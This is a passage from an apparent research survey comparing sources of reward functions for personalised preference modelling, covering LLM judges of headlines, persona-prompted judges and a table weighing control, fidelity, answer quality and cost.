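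Another result from the same study suggests the opposite. A stronger, general-purpose judge was given examples of the author's writing and scored each headline from 1 to 10. Its scores had almost no correlation with ROUGE (0.099), and the headlines it rated highest scored slightly worse than the trained model's rivals picked by the small judge. Yet it ranked the author's real headline in the top five of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice the 16.7% expected by chance. The real headline may have ranked highly because it matched the author's style, or just because a professional headline was better than most of the machine-written ones.

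Persona prompts look slightly better in tests against people's own choices, where SynthesizeMe's written personas helped a judge predict what Chatbot Arena users chose. PersonalLLM's persona baseline isn't useful evidence here, because its judge was a reward model.

Together with Collina and colleagues' results, this suggests combining a varied set of prompted judges and using a person's real choices to determine how much each one counts. This combination can be useful even though a description alone may capture the person poorly. The evidence on personas is mostly from small or older models, and stronger ones may follow a description more faithfully.

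### How the sources compare

The right source depends on what an experiment is meant to show. Rules and attribute weights suit studies of how correlation between users' preferences affects a method, because the researcher can set that correlation in advance. Showing that a method serves real people requires choices made by identified people, at least for the final test. In the table, answer quality means how reliably a source ranks good answers above bad ones.

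| Source of reward functions | Control over correlation | Fidelity to real people | Answer quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward models | Low, since many share training data | Weak for individuals | High where one answer is clearly right | Free to download, one run per model |
| Choices of identified people | Low, since the people determine it | Best available, though gains over a shared model are often small | Good with enough shared data | High: many raters and several choices each |
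| Sets calibrated to anonymous votes | Indirect, through the split on each pair | Matches how groups divide, not individuals | Follows the voters | Several votes per pair, several models to train |
| Length rules | Complete | Very low | None: content doesn't count | Almost nothing |
| Attribute weights | High, after correcting for shared causes such as length | Plausible tastes in unknown proportions | Good if helpfulness and correctness keep enough weight | One public model |
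| Principal component directions | High on the data that produced them | Unknown until fitted to 5 to 15 choices | Uneven | One run over existing pairs |
| Models trained on separate datasets | Moderate, through the choice of data | Reflects a dataset's goal more than a person | Good for that goal, sometimes harmful otherwise | One model to train or download per user |
| Heads of one ensemble | Low, and sensitive to the set-up | Low until fitted to a user's choices | Close to an ordinary reward model's | Under 1% extra computation |
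| Prompt variants with fitted weights | Moderate, through prompts and weights | Good for a crowd's film ratings, uncertain for individuals | Depends on the language model | One model call per variant, and many ratings to fit |
| Persona-prompted judges | Uncertain, since a description may have little effect | From chance to about 62% in the tests above | Depends on the language model | One or more model calls per comparison |
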